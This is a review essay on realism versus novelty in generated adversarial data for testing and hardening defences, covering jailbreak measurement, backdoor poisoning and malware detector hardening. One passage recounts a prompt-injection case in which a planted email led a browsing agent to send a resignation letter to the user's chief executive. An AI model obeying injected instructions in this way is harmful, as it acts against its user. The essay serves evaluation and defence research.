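# Realism versus novelty in synthetic adversarial data for safety evaluation

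## What realism and novelty mean in generated attack data

Synthetic adversarial data are attacks that a program, a model or a researcher makes to test or train a defence. The defence might be a spam filter, a malware scanner, a classifier that screens messages to a chatbot, or the chatbot itself. Observed attacks, by contrast, come from records of real use, such as a saved copy of a phishing page or malicious file that someone sent. A new product has no such records, and an older product's records may describe methods that attackers no longer use. Software companies and academic researchers therefore use attack generators, which range from a person with a list of topics to a language model that learns by trial and error.

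Developers of an attack generator must decide how closely its output should follow known attacks. Output that follows them closely tests the defence on problems it has probably met before, but attacks that stray far from them may not work, or may be ones no attacker would bother with. Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends first writing dozens of examples per category by hand, "as similar as possible to what the system would encounter in production", and then using software to generate more from them. It also says that adversarial test sets, unlike ordinary ones, should probe out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model usually sees. Both pieces of advice can be right, depending on what "similar" and "unlike" refer to.

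### Testing a defence and training one

Tests of a detector usually estimate its false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Tests of attacks on a language model usually estimate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. People read these figures as forecasts of how the defence will do in use, so the mix of attacks in the test matters a great deal, and so do the harmless inputs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, warns that a model which refuses every sensitive question will look robust on a test made only of attacks.

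Hardening means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. The mix of attacks matters less for hardening, because the training set isn't used to predict which attacks will occur. An attack that could never occur might still help a model learn a better rule. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that unrealistic attacks sometimes hardened models as well as realistic ones and sometimes helped only a little.

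The two uses can also interfere with each other. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that includes both. Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent, searched for successful attacks, and then trained the agent to resist them. The company can also add techniques that it sees outside attackers using. After a round of this training, repeating the same attacks would mostly show that the agent had learned to resist them, so a new search by the attacking model would be a better test.

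### Jailbreaks, poisoning, malware and shift

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a jailbreak study into parts, starting with a set of harmful requests. A jailbreaking method transforms each request or alters the settings of the system that receives it. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the response counts as a success. A generator can vary the requests, the transformations or both, so "new jailbreak" can mean different things.

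Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which aims to make the model fail on a few chosen inputs, from backdoor poisoning. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples and later adds the same pattern to inputs they want the model to get wrong. The attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data and the later inputs. A synthetic backdoor attack is realistic only if it meets this requirement, however convincing the poisoned examples look.

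A malware detector reads features of a program, such as the permissions it requests, and labels the program harmful or harmless. Attackers want a harmful program to be labeled harmless and still do its harm. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include malware among the attacks that must carry a payload. The attacker may submit any file that still does its job. Changing the feature values that a detector reads is easy, but the new values may not match any program that runs.

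Distribution shift is a difference between the data a defence was built on and the data it later receives. When it develops over time, researchers call it concept drift. Attackers cause only some of this shift deliberately. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined a commercial detector of phishing pages and attributed most of its failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Even data that perfectly imitated the previous year's deliberate evasions would have missed most of those failures.

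### Three senses of realism

People call an attack realistic when it is feasible (it could exist and work in the world), when it resembles recorded attacks, or when attackers are likely to use something like it. An attack can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

Feasibility depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers do not mind. Many papers on defences at the time assumed that the attacker had to keep every change too small for a person to see. The pirates have no such constraint, so a test built from invisible changes would omit the crude ones they actually make.

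Researchers often measure resemblance to real attacks in place of feasibility, probably because resemblance is easier to measure. A synthetic malware record can match real records on the average of every feature and still correspond to no working file. A working attack may also look unlike any attack already collected.

How likely an attack is to be used depends on the attacker's motive and the effort required. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews an attack on a healthcare detection model whose designers presented it as realistic. The attacker would need help from technical staff inside the organisation, and with that help could bypass the detector altogether. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds similar problems in a survey of allegedly real-world cases. In some, a successful attack would not achieve a real attacker's goals.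 In others, academics attacked production systems without malice, which shows that the attacks work but leaves open whether anyone would want to use them.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers favour low-effort tactics, some of them decades old, over attacks that use a model's gradients (the derivatives that show which small change to an input would move the output most). They also object to measuring an attacker's effort by the number of queries to the target, because this ignores time, which matters to a real criminal. In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. They concede that their evidence is limited, since an attack that used gradients might leave no trace of having done so. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting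 network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese for the absence of any concrete evidence of such attacks. This absence is a reason to give gradient-based attacks a low weight in a forecast, but it does not make them infeasible.

### Novelty, and attacks that are both new and feasible

An attack's novelty is how much it differs from a stated set of known attacks, so the term is meaningless unless that set is given. An attack can differ in its wording, its technique or the harm intended. A phishing email that names a different bank is new only in wording. One that puts its message in a picture is new in technique if the known set contains only plain text. One that tries to get the recipient's software agent to resign from the recipient's job is new in harm if the known set contains only theft.

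That last case, from OpenAI's account of Atlas, is an instance of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. The attacking model placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI describes the attacker's discoveries as "novel, realistic", and both words are accurate in a narrow sense. The attacks were feasible, because the attacking model could test each candidate on a simulated copy of the agent and see how it responded. Some of the strategies had not appeared in the company's own human red-teaming campaign (people paid or asked to attack the system) or in the outside reports it had received. OpenAI doesn't say how many were new, and its post gives no evidence of how likely criminals are to use such attacks.

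An attack can be both novel and feasible, as every technique now on record was before anyone observed it. Novelty does conflict with resemblance to recorded attacks, almost by definition, so anyone who measures realism by resemblance alone will see a trade-off between realism and novelty that is partly a result of the measure they chose.

### How researchers measure realism and coverage

The most direct way to check whether an attack is feasible is to run it or have someone look at it. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) read 120 prompts from an early generator at Google, which had a language model combine lists of harmful topics, text formats and places into test prompts. They judged 92.5% to be of good quality and useful for testing. Automatic classifiers can judge prompts at larger scale, but Google's guide advises using human raters to correct them where the policy is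 loosely defined, as with hate speech.

Such checks are worthwhile because labels on published attack sets can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had labeled as forbidden political activity. They found that complying with one would clearly have broken the provider's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. The same collection included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study counts an answer to such a request as a successful attack, even though there is nothing wrong with answering it.

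The judge of success introduces error as well. Suppose that the true probability of success is $\alpha$, that the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes, and that it wrongly counts a share FPR of failures. The expected attack success rate is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have $\alpha = 0.5$ and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge's errors are distributed differently on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Measured success also depends on the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability 0.01, at least one of 392 tries succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98. The same researchers resubmitted plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that makes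 responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88%, under a different judge. An attack can therefore use a very new technique and succeed little more often than repeated plain requests.

For resemblance, researchers usually turn each item into a list of numbers and measure distances to a reference set of real items. The best-developed measures come from work on synthetic data in general. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, define three. Let $S_r^{\alpha}$ be the smallest region that contains a share $\alpha$ of the real data, so that it holds the typical cases and leaves out the outliers. Let $S_g^{\beta}$ be the same for the generated data. Then

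$$P_\alpha = \Pr(X_g \in S_r^{\alpha}), \qquad R_\beta = \Pr(X_r \in S_g^{\beta}),$$

where $X_g$ is a generated item and $X_r$ a real one. With attacks as the data, $\alpha$-precision ($P_\alpha$) is the share of generated attacks that fall where typical observed attacks lie, and $\beta$-recall ($R_\beta$) is the share of observed attacks that fall where typical generated ones lie. The ideal value of $P_\alpha$ is $\alpha$ itself, at every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A generator that produces only the most typical cases overshoots, and the measure penalises it. Both curves are ideal only if the generated and real distributions are identical.

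The third measure, authenticity, is the share of generated items that are not copies. A generated item counts as a copy if it lies closer to its nearest real item than any other real item does. In an illustration with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.9, Alaa and colleagues show a generator with precision 8/9, recall 4/9 and authenticity 9/10. Nearly everything it makes looks typical and little is copied, but it covers fewer than half of the real cases.

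Authenticity proved useful when Alaa and colleagues rescored a 2020 competition to synthesise intensive-care records. The winning entry, which had added random noise to the real records, did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic of the 16 submissions. An attack generator could also do well on precision and recall by copying attacks from its archive with small changes.

These measures favor imitation over exploration, though. A feasible attack that uses a new technique will tend to fall outside $S_r^{\alpha}$, as will gibberish, so precision penalizes both. Recall covers only attacks that someone has already observed. Authenticity rules out near-copies, but this ensures new wording at most. A generator with perfect precision and recall would reproduce the observed data in its exact proportions, which is the right aim for sharing medical records but a doubtful one for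 anticipating attackers.

The measures also have technical faults. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that earlier versions of precision and recall could fail to detect that two distributions were identical, and proposed replacements. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) then ran simple artificial checks on six such pairs of measures, including the pair from Alaa and colleagues, and every measure failed many of the checks. This result is harder to dismiss because two of the three authors had helped to devise $\alpha$-precision. The paper concludes that no current measure can show that synthetic data are good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another set. In 64 dimensions, the best attainable summary score for $\alpha$-precision was about 0.5, a score that meant bad data in fewer dimensions.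 All the measures also missed a large difference in one feature when many others were identical, and an attack may well differ from a harmless input in just that way. Researchers still use $\alpha$-precision, for instance on synthetic tables in *Creation begins with understanding* (2026).

Coverage is the share of a stated space of possible attacks that a test set reaches, while diversity is how much the attacks within a set differ from each other. A set with widely varied phrasing can still cover only a small part of the space. Coverage is commonly measured by writing a taxonomy and counting how much of it the set reaches. *AART* reported 0.41 keyword matches for geographic regions per prompt in its generated data, against less than 0.03 in each of four older public collections. The comparison favours the new generator, since the older sets weren't built to cover regions. The keyword count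 also missed some references. Human readers found that 96.7% of a sample of 120 prompts referred to the intended region, often through a city or landmark that wasn't on the keyword list. Five regions made up 53.4% of all the matches, which would not have shown up in a simple count of regions reached.

Counts based on a taxonomy cover only what its makers thought to include. The Stanford chapter adds hazards that arise when a language model fills in the categories. The model may favour typical cases over rare ones or repeat a few templates, so that 10,000 items provide only as much information as a far smaller set. If it belongs to the same family as the model under test, it may also avoid weaknesses the two share. The chapter suggests comparing the difficulty of generated items with that of 20 to 50 human-written ones before trusting the rest.

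### Why a single average is not enough

A hypothetical detector shows how these distinctions affect the miss rate. It misses 2% of attacks that use the known technique A, 60% of those that use the new technique B, and 80% of those that use C, a feasible technique that nobody will use. Future attacks will be 90% A and 10% B, so the true miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.8%.

| Mix of attacks | A | B | C | Miss rate |
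|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future use | 90% | 10% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Test that imitates the record | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Test that explores | 50% | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| All attackers move to B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The imitating test's average is closer to the truth, at 5.8 points too low, while the exploring test's is 28.2 points too high. C contributes 20 of the exploring test's 36 points. But the imitating test contains no information about B, which will account for about three quarters of all future misses. If the exploring test's makers publish the miss rate for each technique, anyone can weight the rates of 2%, 60% and 80% by the forecast shares of 90%, 10% and 0% to get 7.8%. If the forecast changes, they can recalculate the average with new weights without running the test again.

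The calculation can't be done from the 36% alone, because very different detectors can have the same average on that test. A detector that missed 72% of A and nothing else would average a 36% miss rate on the test and would miss 64.8% of attacks in future use. One that missed no A, 44% of B and all of C would also average 36%, but would miss only 4.4% in future use. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in published jailbreak studies, and found that such faults often can't be corrected afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed logs.

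Reweighting requires someone to set the weights by judging how likely each technique is to be used. The generated examples of B must also be about as hard to detect as the B attacks that criminals will send, so resemblance still matters within a technique even when the technique is new. If the test never included a technique D, there is no miss rate for D to reweight.

The 7.8% is an average-case failure rate, which is how often the defence will fail over a stated mix of attacks. The worst-case rate is the highest that an attacker can reach within stated limits. For the same detector, that is 60% if attackers can use A and B, and 80% if they can also use C, whether or not anyone plans to use it. A static attack set, which stays the same whatever defence it meets, gives an average over its own contents. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, searches for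 the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of play matters because a procedure that ignores the defender's model always produces a fixed distribution of attacks, and a defender who collects samples can train against it. If the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to collect, and the 90 and the 10 in the table can change as soon as the defence does.

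## Training on unrealistic attacks to resist realistic ones

Hardening a model can take thousands of attacks, and attacks that work on real files or text are slow to make. Altering feature values directly is much faster, but many of the resulting attacks are infeasible. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on attacks made this way protects a model against feasible ones. They found partial protection for text classifiers, complete protection for botnet detectors and almost none for a Windows malware detector.

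### Feature space and problem space

A malware detector usually receives a program's features as a list of numbers, such as a 1 for each permission the program requests. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of possible lists the feature space. They write $\varphi$ for the mapping from objects to lists. The difference between the spaces hardly matters for images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. For software, however, $\varphi$ generally can't be inverted, because an altered list may correspond to many programs or to none.

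Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a feasible attack. The attack must use only transformations available to the attacker, which for a compiled program usually means adding code, since removing it may break something. The altered object must preserve the semantics the attacker cares about, so malware must still do its harm. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the paper defines this condition by a suite of tests. The object must also be plausible to a person who inspects it, which means resembling ordinary objects rather than recorded attacks. Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, such as a step that strips out unused code before the file reaches the model.

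Meeting these conditions alters features that the attacker had no wish to alter. If $z$ is the original program, $x = \varphi(z)$ its features and $\mathbf{T}$ the sequence of changes, then

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ holds the side effects. Adding one call to a system function, for example, may mean importing other code that the call needs. The side effects can help the attacker or hurt them, and for software it is generally impossible to calculate which in advance.

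Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a feasible attack on an object exists only if some change to its features succeeds within the limits that feasibility places on features. A detector that resists every feature change within those limits therefore also resists every feasible attack. This is probably the best argument for training on infeasible attacks, since they come from a larger set that includes the feasible ones. But no training run covers the whole set. A generator returns a sample, which may come from a region that contains no feasible attacks.

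### The three experiments

The defender in the study has full access to the model but lacks either the attacker's method or the computing power to run it at scale. Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one copy of each model on infeasible attacks and another on the same number of feasible ones, then attacked both with a feasible method. They report robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

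The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes), offensive tweets and news articles (AG News). Each model trained for one pass on ordinary data and four on attacks. The feasible attack was TextFooler, which replaces influential words with near-synonyms, and the infeasible one was DeepWordBug, which changes letters inside words. An automatic proofreader filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug attacks and 7.31% of TextFooler's. "Infeasible" is a slightly odd word here, because anyone can type a misspelled word. DeepWordBug's attacks look implausible and often don't survive preprocessing, whereas an infeasible malware record may describe a program that nobody could build.

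On film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.49% to 9.34% after training on DeepWordBug's misspellings and to 17.72% after training on TextFooler's own synonym substitutions. Even the better model still misclassified more than four in five attacked reviews. DeepWordBug training never matched TextFooler training, even when extended from 5 passes to 20.

The feasible attack may be less realistic than its label suggests. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the hardening study, surveyed 378 people about texts from leading attack methods. It concludes that existing text attacks are impractical where people read the result, since readers may notice the odd wording or miss the intended meaning. TextFooler is a better model of an attacker whose text only has to get past a machine.

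The botnet detectors were neural networks that looked for traffic from networks of hijacked computers, each trained for one of three botnets called Neris, Rbot and Virut. Their input features must satisfy arithmetic constraints. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method from image research, follows the model's gradient without enforcing these constraints, and none of its examples satisfied them. FENCE, the feasible attack, also follows the gradient but adjusts related features together, and all of its examples satisfied the constraints. Under FENCE, the unhardened Neris detector caught no attacks, but all three detectors caught every attack after training with either method.

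PGD training also reduced ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. On Virut, ROC AUC fell from 79.96 to 78.75 with PGD training and to 71.91 with FENCE training. An ROC AUC of 100 means that the detector ranks every botnet example above every harmless one, and 50 is no better than chance.

There are reasons to be careful with the perfect scores, though. The Rbot detector was poor even before hardening, with an AUC of only 63.52. AUC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold for calling traffic harmful, and robust accuracy counts only botnet examples, so a hardened model that had only become more likely to flag traffic could do well on both. The paper's prose gives slightly different figures from its table, including 99.70% robust accuracy instead of 100%, but the differences don't affect the comparison.

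For Windows malware, the model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The feasible attack, AIMED, alters actual program files and runs each variant on an isolated machine to check that it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared it with PGD and with two versions of MoEvA2, a search method that can take written rules into account. Only one version had rules, such as a limit on how many imported functions a record could list given its stated total.

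Before hardening, the model's accuracy under the AIMED attack was 76.25%. Training on AIMED's own examples raised it to 95.24%, while training on PGD's examples raised it only to 76.83%, a gain of roughly six files in a test set of about 1,069. Training on MoEvA2's examples lowered accuracy slightly, to 75.75% with rules and 75.35% without, even though every example generated with the rules satisfied all of them. Increasing the number of infeasible examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

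The main results, as robust accuracy in percent:

| Data | Attack in the test | No hardening | Infeasible training | Feasible training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
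| News articles | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 (PGD) | 95.24 |

PWWS is a second synonym attack, which neither kind of text training used.

### Direction, aggressiveness and features changed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the two kinds of attack move an input. If a feasible attack moves it by the vector $u$ and an infeasible one moves it by $v$, the cosine similarity

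$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

is 1 when both go in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also define a measure of distance called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means that $\hat{x}$ is as far from $x$ as $x^{nn}$ is. Dividing by the neighbour's distance makes it possible to compare data measured on different scales.

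| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, infeasible | Aggressiveness, feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They argue that infeasible attacks help when they move examples in the same direction as feasible ones, by about the same distance, and change the same features. This fits the malware result well. PGD altered nearly all of the 24,222 features, while MoEvA2 altered only those describing how often each byte value occurs. AIMED changed byte frequencies and many features that record imported functions, and it altered 266 features in every example.

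The account explains the difference between text and botnets less well. Realistic and unrealistic attacks are about as similar in direction for text as for botnets, and they are much more similar in aggressiveness for text. FENCE went about four times as far as PGD on Neris and Virut. Dyrmishi and colleagues call these values similar because the differences, 0.37 and 0.41, are small in absolute terms, but the ratio seems the more natural comparison. Going by the table alone, one would expect training on infeasible attacks to work better for text than for botnets, but it worked better for botnets.

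The botnet result seems to have occurred because both attacks exploited the same weakness. Each made its largest change to the same feature, a count of bytes sent from a port that botnets commonly use. Once the model stopped relying on that feature, it hardly mattered which attack it had been trained on. For the text result, Dyrmishi and colleagues instead point to how widely the examples were spread. TextFooler's examples were more dispersed than DeepWordBug's, with a dispersion score 71.7% higher for positive film reviews. However, the score is a sum of distances, so it also rises with the number of successful attacks.

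The comparison across cases has other problems. For text, the researchers measured direction at the model's last hidden layer, where any successful attack probably has to move towards the other class, so high similarity there is less informative than high similarity between lists of features. The average of 42.26 for AIMED has a standard deviation of 629.34. (The conference paper printed that deviation beside MoEvA2, and Dyrmishi's thesis moves it to AIMED.) Scores of about 9,400 for 0.45% of the files and zero for the rest would produce an average and deviation of that size. A few extreme files may account for most of the gap, and the median would have been more useful.

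The three cases also used different models and different ways of hardening them. A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers generated the PGD malware examples against a separate neural network and then trained the forest on them. Some of PGD's failure may come from that substitution. The thesis acknowledges that each case rests on a single fixed model.

### The cost of feasible attacks

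Infeasible attacks are of interest mainly because feasible ones take longer to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the average time to generate one example and found that feasible attacks were between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower. For text, the infeasible DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds, while the feasible PWWS and TextFooler took 0.57 and 0.7 seconds. For botnets, the infeasible PGD took 0.12 seconds and the feasible FENCE took 0.95. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds and the feasible AIMED took 45.3.

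Even at the largest ratio, generating 1,500 AIMED examples at 45.3 seconds each takes about 19 hours of computing, which is manageable for a company that sells a malware detector. Training on them raised accuracy under attack by 19 points, while training on 6,000 PGD examples, which took 12 seconds to generate, barely raised it. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED, so giving up feasibility saved little time there.

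Comparing computing time also leaves out the engineering work. For realistic attacks, someone has to design changes that keep a program working or write down the rules its features must obey, and malware needs an isolated machine to run on. PGD is already implemented in standard software libraries.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, found a way to keep attacks mostly feasible while avoiding most of the time needed to produce them. They hardened a component of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did while running, such as the files it opened and the commands it executed. Producing one report takes 150 seconds, and they estimated that full training on real programs would take about seven years on their equipment. Instead they edited the reports directly, allowing only edits that an attacker could bring about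 by changing the program, and this took about 45 hours. They checked by hand, for a few programs, that such edits matched changes that left the malware working.

As they point out, an attacker has to produce a working file, while a defender needs only the features such a file would have. MoEvA2 with rules was also an attempt to work from features alone, and it failed, so a lot depends on how the allowed changes are specified. Its rules excluded some impossible records, whereas Tsingenopoulos and colleagues started from a list of changes an attacker can make.

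### When the training attack is also the test

In the malware experiment, the model that did well was trained on AIMED and then tested against it, while the models that did badly were trained on something else. This shows that infeasible attacks were a poor substitute for AIMED, but it can't show that training on AIMED would protect against a different feasible attack. Some of the 19-point gain may come from learning patterns specific to AIMED, such as the 266 features it changes every time. The comparison also gives the second defender a copy of the attacker's method, which the study assumes a defender doesn't have.

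The text experiment did include a second feasible attack, PWWS. Training on TextFooler improved models' robustness to PWWS by 15.29 points on film reviews, 26.5 on tweets and 13.35 on news, while training on DeepWordBug improved it by 7.35, 9.56 and 7.5 points. The advantage of feasible training therefore carried over but shrank. DeepWordBug training achieved 12% to 31% of the gain from TextFooler training when tested against TextFooler, and 36% to 56% when tested against PWWS. Testing only against TextFooler would have considerably understated how useful DeepWordBug's misspellings were. PWWS is still a mild test of transfer, because it replaces words with synonyms just as TextFooler does.

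The botnet result is less open to this objection, because the PGD-trained detectors were trained without FENCE examples. The result may still depend on the one feature that both attacks exploited, and there was no second feasible attack to test this with.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues independently support the malware result and partly answer the objection. Before hardening, their attacker succeeded on 73.8% of malware reports when it could make up to 1,000 edits. Gradient-based training lowered this only to 72.2%, while training on feasible edits lowered it to 0%. With up to 2,000 edits, the success rate was 80.2% before hardening, 71.8% after gradient-based training and 1.6% after training on feasible edits. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%.

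For the final test, they trained a new attacker from scratch against the hardened model, on reports held out from training. But the new attacker chose from the same list of permitted edits as the old one, and the malware came from only three families.

### Hardened malware detectors since then

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, carried out the test that was missing from the Windows experiment, on Android apps. They hardened seven kinds of detector on one of two feasible attacks and tested each detector against both. One attack, APG, comes from Pierazzi and colleagues and chooses its changes greedily, app by app. The other, REPLICANT, learns a general strategy by trial and error. Both had the same set of possible changes and full access to the detector. After 15 rounds of training, the average attack success rates were:

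| Detector hardened on | Attacked with REPLICANT | Attacked with APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Both training sets were feasible, so feasibility can't explain the difference between the rows. McFadden and colleagues attribute it to diversity, since APG repeatedly uses a small group of changes, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. This is plausible and agrees with the wider spread of TextFooler's examples, but the study didn't vary diversity on its own, and the two attacks also differ in strength. Contrary to the average, on two of the seven detectors APG attacks succeeded slightly less often after APG training than after REPLICANT training. Hardening on REPLICANT also reduced ordinary performance more. In the first month, the average F1 score (which combines missed malware and false alarms) was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after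 hardening on APG, and 74.8 after hardening on REPLICANT.

The same researchers then hardened detectors using only half of the possible changes and gave the attacker the rest in stages. Against detectors hardened on REPLICANT, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the half used in training and 91.3% of the time with the full set. The success rate was even higher, 96.1%, against detectors hardened on APG. All of the changes were feasible, but training protected the detectors against the changes they had seen and gave almost no protection against an attacker with new ones.

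Routine updates can also undo hardening. Over three years of Android data, hardened detectors that received no updates let through 0.1% of attacks from a fixed attacker, but they performed poorly at ordinary detection. When McFadden and colleagues updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, ordinary detection improved greatly, but attack success rose to 19.4%. Adding fresh adversarial examples to the updates kept attack success at 0.6%. An attacker who kept adapting would probably succeed more often, because the strategy tested here dated from the original training period.

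Other studies of malware detectors disagree about how much feasibility matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the data, features, model and training settings for Android detectors. They found that feasible examples help preserve accuracy on ordinary apps, that the gain in robustness depends on the other choices, including the type of model and the proportion of attacks in the training data, and that adding more adversarial examples can help. Dyrmishi and colleagues had concluded the opposite about infeasible examples, writing that if these bring no improvement at small scale "they will never do". That was a strong conclusion to draw from two experiments, each with a single type of model.

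Bostani and colleagues recommend judging hardening against how robust the model was beforehand. One simple way is to measure the share of the original errors under attack that training removed. AIMED training removed about 80% of them in the Windows case, while TextFooler training removed about 13% on film reviews. Training on feasible attacks therefore worked much better in the Windows case than on film reviews, a difference that the comparison with infeasible training tends to obscure.

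Generic gradient methods have had mixed results. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examined detectors that adapt each month to new malware and concluded that adversarial training designed for image attacks does not carry over to them. Adversarial training on the original data was essential against PGD. Against MalGuise, an attack that modifies program files, it added little robustness and badly damaged ordinary detection. The undefended detector already resisted MalGuise surprisingly well, so training had less room to improve it.

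*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, studies detectors that read a program's bytes directly instead of a summary of its features. According to CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), a report on the project, a generic gradient-guided method did improve the robustness of these detectors. The method came from other fields with discrete data, which may be why it did better than PGD had on lists of features. Training on low-effort versions of an attack also usually protected against the full version, and in the best case reduced its success rate from 90% to 5%. Training on some attacks also raised robustness to others. The low-effort versions take less computing time but still make the kind of change that the real attacker makes, which PGD's examples in the Windows experiment did not.

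Another approach is to build the detector so that certain attacks can't work, which removes the need to generate them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) does this with monotonic models, whose suspicion score never falls when a feature increases. An attacker who can only increase features can't lower the score, however many harmless-looking parts they add. This guarantee depends on how the features are defined. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let their attacker replace file names as well as add them, and if a detector has a feature for a particular file name, replacing that name lowers the feature. The 2025 paper therefore argues that part of the solution is the mapping from programs to features, which malware experts write.

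## Predicting next month's malware from past change

Most of the hardening studies tested detectors on attacks the researchers had generated themselves. A harder test is whether generated attacks help a detector catch the malware that criminals release later. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on Windows files with two kinds of generator. The first searched for inputs that fool the current classifier. The second learned how malware families (groups of related malicious programs) had changed in the past and applied similar changes to current samples. Adding the second generator's samples to the training data modestly improved detection of later malware, while adding the first generator's samples made almost no difference.

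### Why malware might change predictably

Bošanský and colleagues give three reasons to expect changes in malware to be somewhat predictable. The first is inertia, since a family that spreads quickly in one period will probably keep spreading in the next. The second is imitation. When some malware authors start using a new vulnerability, type of encryption or way to make money, others tend to learn of it and copy it. The third is adaptation to detection. Malware authors lose revenue when the major antivirus products catch their files, so they have a strong motive to make small, easy changes that break the simple patterns many of those products look for.

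There is direct evidence for adaptation. *Trident* (2026) cites an earlier finding that malware developers often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the results and revise the code until no scanner flags them. Inertia is less useful to a generator than it sounds, because a detector retrained every month also benefits from it, since last month's files already contain the family that is spreading.

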